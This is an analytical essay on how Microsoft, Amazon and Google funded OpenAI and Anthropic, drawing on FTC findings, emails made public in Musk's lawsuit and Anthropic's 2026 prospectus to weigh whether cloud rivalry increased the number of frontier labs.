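# How rivalry among Microsoft, Amazon and Google financed competing frontier AI labs

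## Cloud companies, frontier AI labs and the claim that links them

A cloud company builds, powers and maintains very large data centres and rents computing on their servers to customers, who use it to run their software. The three largest are Amazon, with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, with Azure, and Google, with Google Cloud. The industry calls firms of this size hyperscalers. All three also develop in-house AI models, such as Google's Gemini, yet they have all invested billions of dollars in independent companies whose models compete with their own. Most of that money has gone to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both are frontier labs, meaning developers whose best models are among the most capable in the world.

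A common explanation is that rivalry led each cloud company to pay to keep a lab going, because each needed a leading model to offer its customers. According to this explanation, the financing claim, the world ended up with more frontier labs than it would otherwise have had. Judging the claim requires knowing what the labs were short of.

### Why a lab needs a cloud company

The shortage was of compute, the chips and chip time a developer uses to train and run AI models. Training sets the billions of numbers inside a model by running large amounts of text and other data through thousands of chips in parallel. Once the model is finished, producing each answer, which engineers call inference, takes more chip time, so the bill grows with the number of users.

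The fullest official account of the labs' needs is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The study cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion and that he expected costs of $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. One cloud company told the FTC that the quality of results was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources".

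To build its own data centres, a young lab would have to pay for chips, buildings, fast networks, cooling and power long before its models earned anything. Microsoft's capital spending reached $19 billion in one quarter of 2024, nearly all of it for cloud and AI. When the FTC staff wrote, outsiders could use Google's and Amazon's own AI chips only by renting time on them. Even renting was hard in 2023, when some developers reportedly waited months for servers. So a lab without data centres needed either the money to rent machines or a richer company willing to lend them.

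### Three forms of support

The simplest help is cash in return for shares or convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares on agreed terms. Amazon began by investing $1.25 billion in Anthropic in autumn 2023. *Amazon's big bet on Anthropic looks even more important* (Colvin and Robison, 2023), an article in Fortune, describes the investment. Such a stake need not carry voting rights. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, describes the holders of its non-voting shares as primarily "strategic business partners".

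A cloud company can also invest by discounting compute or giving it away. *Tech giants, not unicorns, lead the race to deliver on AI’s promise* (Moore and Lang, 2025) reports that most of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023 was credit to spend on Microsoft's cloud, and only a small part was cash. It is hard for outsiders to tell how generous such terms are. The FTC staff found that some partners' discounts were significantly larger than certain advertised ones, and Google was then advertising about 56 per cent off some AI machines for a three-year commitment. But the staff did not collect the prices that other large customers negotiate in private, so part of what looks like a subsidy may be ordinary bulk pricing.

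The remaining form is sales through cloud marketplaces, where a cloud company's customers can buy access to a range of models. Amazon runs Bedrock, Microsoft runs the Azure AI Model Catalog, and Google runs Vertex AI. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, uses Bedrock to access the models behind its voice assistant. Anthropic earned 48 per cent of its revenue through marketplaces in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

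A cloud backer is a company that both invests in a lab and sells it compute. Much of the money it invests comes back to it when the lab buys that compute, a pattern FTC staff call circular spending. Labs make minimum-spend commitments, which are promises to pay a supplier a set sum whether or not they use the capacity. Anthropic's commitments to the three cloud companies came to at least $276.2 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), published in the newsletter Second Order. Circular spending makes any funding total harder to interpret, because the same dollar can be an investment in a lab and, a few months later, a sale to it.

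### Who has backed whom

AWS was among the donors when OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015, and in November 2016 OpenAI announced that it would run most of its large experiments on Azure. For years afterwards, Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer among the cloud companies, and Google and Amazon were Anthropic's. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, records a further Google investment in Anthropic in January 2025.

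The camps then began to overlap. Amazon signed a cloud deal with OpenAI in autumn 2025, as the technology news site The Information reported. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler lists both a Microsoft stake in Anthropic and an Amazon stake in OpenAI. *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters piece carried by KSL, lists the newest commitments to Anthropic.

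| Date | Cloud company | Lab | Tie | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2016 | Microsoft | OpenAI | Cloud deal for large experiments | OpenAI's announcement |
| Jul 2019 | Microsoft | OpenAI | First investment | FTC |
| Jan 2023 | Microsoft | OpenAI | $10 billion investment | Moore and Lang |
| 2023 | Google | Anthropic | $550 million, then up to $2 billion more | FTC |
| Autumn 2023 | Amazon | Anthropic | $1.25 billion investment | Colvin and Robison |
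| Nov 2024 | Amazon | Anthropic | Further $4 billion | FTC |
| Jan 2025 | Google | Anthropic | Further $1 billion | AI Now Institute |
| Autumn 2025 | Amazon | OpenAI | $38 billion cloud deal | The Information |
| Nov 2025 | Microsoft | Anthropic | $5 billion investment | Siegler |
| Early 2026 | Amazon | OpenAI | $15 billion, with up to $35 billion to follow | Siegler |
| Apr 2026 | Amazon | Anthropic | Up to $20 billion more | KSL |
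| Apr 2026 | Google | Anthropic | $10 billion, within a commitment of up to $40 billion | KSL |
| Nov 2026 | All three | Anthropic | Supply contracts in force as Anthropic goes public | Sean |

By Siegler's rough estimate in March 2026, Amazon owned about 20 per cent of Anthropic and would own 6 per cent of OpenAI if it invested everything it had promised. He estimated that Microsoft owned about 23 per cent of OpenAI and 1.3 per cent of Anthropic, and that Google owned 13 per cent of Anthropic and none of OpenAI. The idea that each cloud company backed one lab therefore fits 2023 much better than 2026.

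### The financing claim in three parts

The Edge Singapore, a business publication, came close to stating the whole claim in early 2024. It reported that after Microsoft invested in OpenAI in January 2023, other technology giants "raced to partner" with leading start-ups, and that such deals could be a "vital lifeline" because hardly anyone else had the infrastructure and the funds. This account contains three separate assertions, about motive, necessity and number, and any one could be false while another is true.

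The claim about motive is that rivalry caused the investments. The timing is consistent with this. Google and Amazon had both promised Anthropic large sums by the end of October 2023, and Colvin and Robison found the American press agreed that Amazon was trying to keep pace with Microsoft and Google. But the timing is also consistent with ordinary demand for cloud business. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had shown that AI models would consume enormous amounts of rented computing, and a cloud company with no rivals would have wanted that business too. FTC staff obtained one cloud company's list of reasons for its partnership, which began with the chance of a large cloud commitment. Siegler sees the stakes partly as counters to competitors' deals and partly as hedges in case the investors' in-house models disappoint. Executives can hold all these motives at once, so the claim depends on whether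 rivalry changed the decision to invest, or at least the amount.

The claim of necessity is about what would have happened to a lab if its cloud backer had not funded it. The strong form is that the lab would have failed, and the weaker form is that it would have fallen behind. In this industry the two may amount to much the same thing, since a lab that trails far enough is no longer at the frontier. Moore and Lang lean towards necessity, arguing that few companies had enough money for such bets. At least one company in the FTC study took a similar view, believing that only a few developers could surpass the best models of the day and that partnerships with cloud companies were an important way to get the compute. However, a party to such a partnership has some reason to view it favourably. The argument also has a gap, because a lab can need a cloud company's servers without needing its investment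 if someone else pays for them.

The claim about number is that more frontier labs survived as a result, and it does not follow from the other two claims. Backing a lab can take the place of building one. Executives at one cloud company agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a partner, according to the FTC staff. If that investment saved one lab but led the company to shelve a lab of its own, the number of labs did not change. By contrast, in another document in the same study, a cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive, which would eventually add a developer.

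In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google also weakened three labs through licence-and-hire deals, in which a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leaders without buying the company. Microsoft made its deal with Inflection, Amazon with Adept and Google with Character.AI. The Edge Singapore reported that Microsoft had earlier invested in both Inflection and Adept, so a cloud company's investment did not guarantee that a lab would last. Any count of the labs that cloud companies have supported should subtract these losses.

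### Three rival readings

Those who think rivalry sustained several labs believe that one company's investment prompted others. TechTarget, a technology publisher, says Microsoft's support of OpenAI led to major investment in other start-ups, with Google and Oracle investing in the Canadian lab Cohere and AWS partnering with Anthropic. The Edge Singapore's account of 2023 also supports this view. Neither publication addresses what the labs would have done without the money, so they offer better evidence that rivalry motivated the investments than that the labs needed them.

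Another view is that other investors would have funded the labs anyway. This is an inference from the labs' funding history more than any one author's thesis, but that history gives it some support. The investors in KSL's list include venture capital firms, an asset manager and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first institutional round of $124 million in 2021; by 2026 the company could raise $65 billion in one round at a valuation of $965 billion. It then sold shares to the public for a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous record was the $75 billion raised in June by SpaceX, the rocket company that had merged with Elon Musk's lab xAI.

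The weak point is timing, because investors in 2026 were buying into a company that already had years of cloud support. Their enthusiasm is poor evidence of how willing investors were in 2023, when the venture firm Spark Capital led a $450 million round and the cloud companies were promising billions. Private investors may also have followed the cloud companies' lead. Siegler holds that Anthropic's $30 billion round in early 2026 came about only because Microsoft and the chip-maker Nvidia had invested first. Markets were also not open to every lab on the same terms. Early that year The Information argued that lenders were nearing the limit of what they would lend to companies that depended on payments from OpenAI, and that cash from the technology giants eased the pressure on OpenAI.

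The AI Now Institute interprets the same history as consolidation, in which the cloud companies picked a few winners and strengthened their own position. Larger models need more compute, it argues, so labs must come to the companies that own the data centres, and those companies recover their investments through cloud bills and shares of revenue. They also control data, talent and routes to customers, such as Microsoft's office software and Google's search engine, which smaller cloud firms lack. In its view, the owners of compute profit from scarcity if it lasts, and from increased use if models become cheap to run. AI Now applies this argument to DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose inexpensive model unsettled stock markets in January 2025. It concludes that "the house always wins", meaning that even a breakthrough in efficiency would leave the cloud companies ahead.

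Others share parts of this view. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when its staff reported, warned that the partnerships can lock labs in and deprive start-ups of key inputs, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Issues Staff Report on AI Partnerships*. Her fellow commissioner Andrew Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, thought the study was too narrow to support such predictions. He wrote that AI may be the most significant challenge yet to the big companies' dominance, though he too wanted the agency to stop them from blunting that challenge by controlling AI innovators.

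AI Now's premise that there was little market demand for the technology no longer holds. Its argument about dependence does not need that premise, because rising demand is one of the cases in which AI Now expects the cloud companies to win. The argument is less convincing about the number of labs. A cloud company that profits from every lab it serves has no obvious reason to want only a few, and may want them all to survive. AI Now and those who credit rivalry could therefore agree on how many labs there are and still disagree about whether those labs are independent competitors.

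### Which evidence bears on which part

Emails and sworn testimony are the best evidence of motive, because they record what executives feared before anyone knew how the investments would turn out. Contracts and securities filings also give some evidence of motive, because they show what each investor asked for in return, but they are most useful for judging how much a lab depends on its backer.

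Funding totals can help show whether the labs needed cloud companies' backing, provided that they separate cash from credits and account for the money that labs return as cloud spending. Comparing labs with and without a cloud backer comes closer to showing what would have happened without that backing. However, this comparison is biased because cloud companies chose labs that already looked promising, so their backing doesn't account for all of those labs' later success.

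The effect on the number of labs is the hardest part of the claim to observe, because nobody can count the labs that would exist without the investments. Economists can use models to work out when rival cloud companies would fund several labs and when they would settle on one. Official inquiries provide evidence on all three parts of the claim, because authorities can compel companies to hand over documents. However, the FTC study covers only three partnerships, and its company documents stop in September 2024. Disputes between labs and their backers can help show whether a lab is able to refuse its cloud backer. A lab that cannot do so adds little to the number of independent developers, however well funded it is.

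## Internal emails and testimony on why the cloud companies invested

The fullest record of one cloud company's motives comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which made public a decade of emails, slide decks and board papers in which Microsoft's executives gave each other their reasons for investing. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left it in February 2018, sued the company in 2024 and later added Microsoft as a defendant. He alleged that OpenAI's leaders had taken his donations for a non-profit and then, with Microsoft's help, turned it into a business that enriched them. The jury sided with the defence in May 2026, according to The American Lawyer (2026). The verdict did not settle why Microsoft invested, because the claim against Microsoft depended on what it knew, whether it assisted a breach and whether Musk had sued in time.

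GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, examined more than 200 of these documents before the trial and cautioned that they were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. His lawyers wanted to show that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI and profited from it, so they had little reason to file documents that showed Microsoft's executives indifferent to OpenAI or doing routine business. One important email became public separately, through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google.

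### Competing for a customer, 2015 and 2016

OpenAI was founded partly in response to Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, emailed Musk that if people were going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of the court emails on the forum LessWrong.

Microsoft had no part in OpenAI's launch. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked his team on 12 December 2015, hours after the announcement, "Did we get called to participate?" He had seen AWS on the list of donors and added that it "seems to have sneaked in there". He also wondered how open the new lab could be if it used only Amazon's cloud. Azure was then five years old and trailed AWS. In the passages GeekWire quotes, Nadella is more concerned about Amazon's presence than about anything OpenAI might invent.

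By August 2016 Microsoft was trying to win OpenAI's cloud business from Amazon. According to a Microsoft slide deck, OpenAI ran its research on AWS under a contract that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million and was due for renewal in September. The deck presented OpenAI as a well-known customer that Microsoft could take from a competitor. The other expected benefits were a "halo effect" for Azure's new service renting out GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and a chance to reach developers and start-ups who did not yet use Azure. These are a sales team's reasons, and much the same ones could have applied to any famous research group.

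Altman told Musk in late August that he had negotiated a compute donation of $50 million over three years. He said Amazon had become difficult about terms, especially marketing commitments, and that its technology was not that good. Microsoft also wanted publicity, and its draft committed both parties to "jointly evangelizing" AI on Azure, starting with Altman and Nadella appearing together at a Microsoft event. Musk replied that this made him feel nauseous, and Altman reported that Microsoft had already agreed to drop it. In the final version, OpenAI alone decided how much promotion to do, and either side could leave at any time.

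PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes a later Microsoft email that gives the price. OpenAI agreed to pay $10 million for $60 million of Azure services, so the "donation" was the $50 million difference. Microsoft's account contradicts GeekWire's earlier interpretation of the emails, which was that OpenAI would pay $50 million. OpenAI paid $0.24 an hour for a GPU that Azure listed at $1.15. Microsoft expected to lose $15 million over the three years, rather than $50 million, because list prices are well above the cost of providing the computing.

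Microsoft and Amazon were clearly competing for OpenAI, which got a better deal as a result. For the same $10 million, OpenAI got more compute, at least by list price, and avoided the marketing duties that had strained its dealings with Amazon. The stakes were small, though, since Microsoft's expected loss was about a thousandth of the $13 billion it eventually committed to OpenAI.

### The refusals of 2017 and 2018

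OpenAI was on course to use up its three-year allowance in half the time. It was training a system to play Dota 2, a video game played by two teams of five. In June 2017 Musk asked Nadella for 10,000 servers with Nvidia's latest GPUs, and told his OpenAI colleagues that the project would help Microsoft promote Azure against other clouds. In August, after the system had beaten a professional player one-on-one, Altman proposed a partnership on the full team game. He thought it would need about $300 million of compute at list prices, and said OpenAI could find some of the money "but not that much".

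Jason Zander, the executive in charge of Azure, was inclined to agree. He believed that Altman's and Musk's fame would build momentum for Azure, and that such heavy demand would push Microsoft to improve its data centres. He was willing to treat a reasonable loss as a marketing expense. Then his team worked out that the deal would cost about $150 million more than the existing contract, and he called it a "non-starter". To justify that, he told Nadella in an email, Microsoft would need at least $500 million of extra revenue that it could not get more efficiently elsewhere. Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure* quotes the email. Microsoft's publicity staff also did not want to promote research on machines beating humans. Microsoft turned the project down, and OpenAI took it to Google.

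Altman had meanwhile returned with a cheaper proposal, in which OpenAI would share its technology with Xbox, Microsoft's games business, in exchange for another $35 million to $50 million in Azure credits. The Xbox team liked the idea but would not pay for it. By January 2018 Brett Tanzer, who was handling the talks, could not easily find anyone at Microsoft willing to sponsor a larger deal. He warned Nadella and others that OpenAI's people had recently been "across the lake", a reference to Amazon's headquarters.

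The executives then argued about whether to let OpenAI go. Nadella thought OpenAI was pushing AI further than any of Microsoft's own teams or outside partners, but complained that Microsoft was merely discounting hardware and learning nothing that helped its own work. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, doubted that OpenAI was close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. He wrote that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited the lab a year earlier and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough. He agreed that another such discount made no financial sense.

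Microsoft's executives nevertheless feared losing OpenAI to Amazon. Scott worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure as it left. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would move to AWS and then produce a major innovation that it shared with Microsoft's competitors. He argued that Microsoft should walk away only if it was convinced that OpenAI would create no intellectual property that gave its cloud partner a unique advantage.

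When the thread became public during the trial, press coverage emphasised Microsoft's fear of losing OpenAI to a rival. *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work*, published by Sherwood News in 2026, says in its full headline that Microsoft "wanted to keep it from Amazon". The executives did want that, but not enough that winter to bear the cost of $35 million to $50 million in credits. Scott ended his remark about Amazon by doubting that OpenAI's goodwill was worth the price. Microsoft did not fund the expansion, and Scott later testified that by March 2018 OpenAI had recently left Azure for Google.

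### What changed by 2019

In July 2019 Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, at least twenty times the value of the credits it had declined to give eighteen months earlier. Amazon was a competitor both times, so competition with Amazon cannot explain the change, and the 2019 documents are mostly about Google.

On 12 June Scott sent Nadella and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates an email with the subject line "Thoughts on OpenAI". *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Internal Tech Emails, 2024) reproduces its opening. Scott wrote that he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" of OpenAI and Google's two AI labs, DeepMind and Google Brain, while they competed over game-playing stunts. He began to take them seriously when they used the infrastructure from that work to build language models that Microsoft "couldn't easily replicate". When he looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google at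 training models, he became "very, very worried".

Scott wrote in the email that Microsoft had taken about six months to train one of its models because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task", and he judged the company "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning, as Confino reports in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (2024). Nadella replied that evening and copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. In the exhibit, Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), he praises the email for explaining "why I want us to do this".

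Scott and Hood put the case to Microsoft's board the same month. In a confidential memo, described in GeekWire's report on Scott's testimony, they warned that Google had used its own training infrastructure to pull ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. Building a programme without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky" because Microsoft lacked experience and talent. Azure also needed a "frontier AI workload", a customer so demanding that serving it would teach Microsoft what infrastructure to build. Google already had this advantage.

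The last point addressed Nadella's 2018 complaint that Microsoft learned nothing from its discounts. The new deal also gave Microsoft a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and exclusive rights to supply its computing. Microsoft could now expect a financial return as well, because OpenAI had created a company that could take investors' money, though it capped their profits. Hood was unimpressed by the cap, which she said was larger than 90 per cent of public companies. She expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure revenue than from the investment.

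Gates disagreed with the plan, and Nadella testified that he was clear about "wanting us to just do our own". In *Elon Musk pushed OpenAI into working with Microsoft*, Windows Central says Gates objected mainly to OpenAI's non-profit structure, and quotes Nadella recalling Gates's warning that "you're going to burn this billion dollars". According to Nadella, he and Scott eventually drove the decision because they found OpenAI's research direction more promising than the alternatives. OpenAI was building large language models with the transformer, the neural network design behind its GPT series.

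In Scott's email, his fear of Google depends on his belief in language models. He had known for years that Google was ambitious in AI, but this troubled him only when he concluded from language models that the ambition was producing something valuable. Gates read the same email and still wanted Microsoft to build its own models. Fear of Google can therefore explain why Microsoft decided to spend heavily on AI, but not why it chose to invest in OpenAI, which also required a belief in OpenAI's research.

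This evidence has weaknesses. Scott was writing to a sceptic and the memo was a request for $1 billion, so there was reason to emphasise the danger from Google in both. Nadella gave his account of the research judgement years later, when the success of GPT models had made it look wise. But lawyers with quite different aims brought the email and the memo forward, one in the government's case against Google and the other in Musk's case against OpenAI, and the two documents are consistent about what worried Microsoft.

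If Gates had won the argument, Microsoft would have funded its own lab and OpenAI would have needed another backer. Nadella told the court that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and that backing OpenAI diverted scarce computing from Microsoft's own AI teams, GeekWire reported. Microsoft therefore strengthened OpenAI partly at the expense of a lab it might have built itself. The board memo suggests that an in-house lab would have been slow to catch up, so backing OpenAI probably gave Google a stronger challenger sooner, but did not necessarily increase the number of labs.

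### Dependence and the expected return

Once the partnership began, Microsoft and OpenAI each had reasons to continue it that had little to do with other cloud companies. In February 2021, during talks about a second investment, Altman told Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet". He said he wanted to make them "a bunch of money" as quickly as possible so that they would be enthusiastic about investing soon. Five years earlier, he had gotten a marketing clause removed from a donation. In March 2021, the companies agreed on an investment of up to $2 billion.

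In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. In the 1980s, IBM had relied on Microsoft, then a small company, for its personal computer's operating system, and Microsoft went on to dominate the business. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" to OpenAI and "taking a massive dependency" on it. He therefore wanted Microsoft to have access to the partnership's intellectual property and to keep developing its own expertise.

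This complicates the claim that rivalry financed the labs, because by 2022 Microsoft had handed over much of its AI research to a partner and would have had reason to protect that position even if Google and Amazon had done nothing. But Nadella was still thinking about competitors. He testified that when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, he wanted to keep the lab's leaders from going to Google or to Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

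Microsoft also expected to make money. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion. According to a footnote, the figure would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, roughly doubling in four years. Musk's lawyer put these numbers to Nadella, who confirmed them but said the return could just as easily have been zero.

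A return of that size might have attracted an investor with no competitors, so the memo weakens the argument that rivalry was necessary for the 2023 investment. It is poor evidence about the original decision in 2019, when Gates expected Microsoft to lose its money. Smith wrote the memo about two months after ChatGPT's release, when OpenAI already had one of the fastest-growing products in history.

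### Whether OpenAI had other options

OpenAI's founders knew early on that they would need a lot of money. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. He argued that researchers cannot keep an experiment in their heads if the result takes much longer, so faster hardware lets them try a wider range of ideas. He estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs. In August he and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, said they wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the start, because the data centre they needed would cost that much alone.

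At the trial, the judge asked Sutskever whether the technology could have become powerful without substantial capital. Sutskever compared the difference to that between an ant and a cat, and added, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer."

Musk was one possible source of the money, but the other founders would not accept his terms. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told him that his proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. According to OpenAI's published timeline of the dispute, which presents its own side, Musk said in January 2018 that the lab was certain to fail unless it merged with Tesla, and in December 2018 that it had to raise billions of dollars a year immediately "or forget it". OpenAI cites these messages to show that he misjudged its prospects. They also show that a founder who knew the lab well thought its existing funding was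 hopelessly inadequate.

OpenAI could also raise money from private investors. Scott testified that he learned at a dinner in 2018 that OpenAI was raising a $500 million round. The investors included Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder and a Microsoft board member. But once Microsoft had committed its $1 billion, it accounted for 85 per cent of the partners' contributions to OpenAI's new company. If that share refers to the $1 billion alone, the other partners had contributed about $175 million.

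Nadella testified that OpenAI was a fledgling lab that no one else was willing to fund. This overstates the case, since Hoffman and others did fund it. Microsoft also had an interest in looking like a rescuer, because Musk was accusing it of helping to exploit a charity. But the other investors contributed much less than Microsoft. Within six months of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, the two companies had built their first AI supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the large language model it released in 2020.

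OpenAI's survival after the refusals of 2017 and 2018 suggests that no single cloud company was indispensable. When Microsoft refused, Google was willing to supply the computing. However, selling a lab computing for one project is a much smaller commitment than investing $1 billion in it, and is not enough for a lab that wants to train far larger models. The documents thus support the weaker form of the necessity claim, that OpenAI would have fallen behind without large-scale backing, but they do not establish that the backing had to come from Microsoft.

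### Amazon's and Google's motives

This evidence mainly concerns Microsoft. Musk did not sue Amazon or Google, and his exhibits show them only from the outside, in Altman's complaint about Amazon's marketing terms and in Google's contract for the Dota project. The exhibits therefore cannot explain why both companies backed Anthropic in 2023. The press accounts that Colvin and Robison found came from outside observers, and Amazon's executives may have argued among themselves as Microsoft's did in 2019.

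OpenAI moved from Amazon to Microsoft in 2016 and then took its most ambitious project to Google. Microsoft's emails show that it had declined to bid for that project, though an outsider might have concluded from these moves that the three companies were in a bidding war. This is a reason to be careful about inferring the companies' motives from the order of events.

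## What the contracts and securities filings show

The terms Amazon and Google obtained when they backed Anthropic became public in autumn 2026, though no comparable set of emails explains why they backed it. On 26 October, as it prepared to sell shares on the stock market, Anthropic filed the first version of its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A prospectus describes a company's business, debts and risks to people who might buy its shares. Anthropic amended the document three times before publishing the final prospectus on 19 November, so some figures changed between versions.

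Figures in a prospectus are more dependable than those in a press report because investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus. An earlier report had put Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud at $200 billion over five years, but the company's October filing gave a minimum of about $114.5 billion over a little more than seven years. Zinner (2026) compared the two figures in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* but could not establish whether they covered the same agreements.

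Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to the October filing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google among them, but no cloud service contract. Readers therefore have to rely on Anthropic's own description in the prospectus of what it owes the cloud companies. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the agreements it published, as the rules allow for information that a company considers confidential and not material to investors. The missing details include chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the amounts of capacity tied to Amazon's.

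The other parties' filings fill few of these gaps. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 relationships, only four of which both sides disclosed by name. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports a $20 billion funding commitment to "a private company". Filings like these are good evidence of obligations, prices and conditions. They don't show motives, as Kevin Scott's 2019 email on why Microsoft was worried does, or what terms Anthropic would have found elsewhere without Google and Amazon.

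### What Anthropic must pay

In the 2 November amendment, Anthropic disclosed minimum-spend commitments to all three cloud companies. The table combines Sean's account of that amendment with Zinner's of the termination clauses.

| | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spend | $121.3 billion | $110.0 billion | $44.9 billion |
| Period | April 2026 to July 2033 | May 2026 to April 2036 | November 2026 to June 2033 |
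| Average per year | $16.5 billion | $11.0 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Anthropic can leave if | Google commits a serious breach and fails to fix it | Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it | Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| Anthropic can cancel part if | No such right reported | No such right reported | Microsoft has not delivered that part of the capacity |

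The Google and Amazon contracts contain a "true-up" clause, which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. If it bought only $100 billion of computing from Google by July 2033, it would owe another $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. A fall in demand for Claude would not release Anthropic from any of the three contracts. Its agreements to rent computing from SpaceX are much looser, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after a short initial period.

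*Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Microsoft's minimum had risen to $47.2 billion by the final prospectus. Anthropic's right to cancel undelivered capacity could matter, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some chips it rents from other companies were arriving late.

Anthropic estimates that it will pay Google and other providers a further $125 billion to $150 billion between 2028 and 2031 for computing on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Anthropic leaves this sum out of its table of commitments because it depends on prices and on how much capacity arrives. Excluding that sum, Anthropic had signed for $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure. Minimum purchases from the three cloud companies made up about 31 per cent of that total.

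Anthropic accepted such terms because it was short of compute. The company says it operates in an environment "where customer demand exceeds available compute", as quoted in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). It has to order compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and it admits that it has underestimated its needs before. Its minimum purchase commitments across all suppliers grew from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion six months later.

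The suppliers benefit before Anthropic uses any chips. A developer can borrow from a bank against a long contract to build the data centre. By Sean's calculation, Amazon's minimum alone equals about 19 per cent of the future business that AWS customers had contracted for at the end of September. But the cloud companies still have to deliver the capacity before they are paid, and the value of their contracts depends on the customer's ability to pay.

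Anthropic can meet its commitments for now. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, against $69.8 billion of commitments falling due in the 12 months after September 2026. But those commitments slightly exceeded a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing, or new money from investors, to cover its commitments and other costs.

### What Google and Amazon pay Anthropic

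Google and Amazon have also agreed to put more money into Anthropic. Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. Preferred shares usually have priority over ordinary shares if a company is sold or wound up. Anthropic could request up to $20 billion more until December 2030. Access to that money depends on conditions under compute agreements with third parties and on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months.

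Google's agreement also gave it an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the price the public paid. Google used the option in full in November, at $83 a share. Purchases under the option reduce the remaining financing by the same amount, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). If Anthropic had drawn nothing else, Google's purchase left about $10 billion of the $20 billion in financing.

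Amazon bought about $5 billion of the same class of Anthropic preferred shares under an agreement signed in April. It then invested another $5 billion from a $20 billion facility, bringing its total investment since 2023 to $18 billion by the end of June. The remaining $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion installments as Anthropic meets computing capacity milestones under its commercial agreements with Amazon.

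These conditions are some evidence of what each investor wanted. Amazon's money is tied to the growth of its cloud relationship with Anthropic, as one would expect from a company trying to fill its data centres. Google's revenue test is more like a condition a cautious lender might set. Neither condition is clear evidence of rivalry, since a cloud company with no competitors might have set it too.

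The conditions in the 2026 agreements weaken the case that cloud money was a lifeline under those deals. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded Google's revenue targets. If it missed them, Google could defer the funding that depends on them, but Anthropic would still owe Google the full minimum for computing. Financing on these terms helps a successful lab expand faster, but it would be least dependable for a lab in trouble. The 2026 terms are little evidence of how badly Anthropic needed help in 2023.

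### Ownership caps and Amazon's old loans

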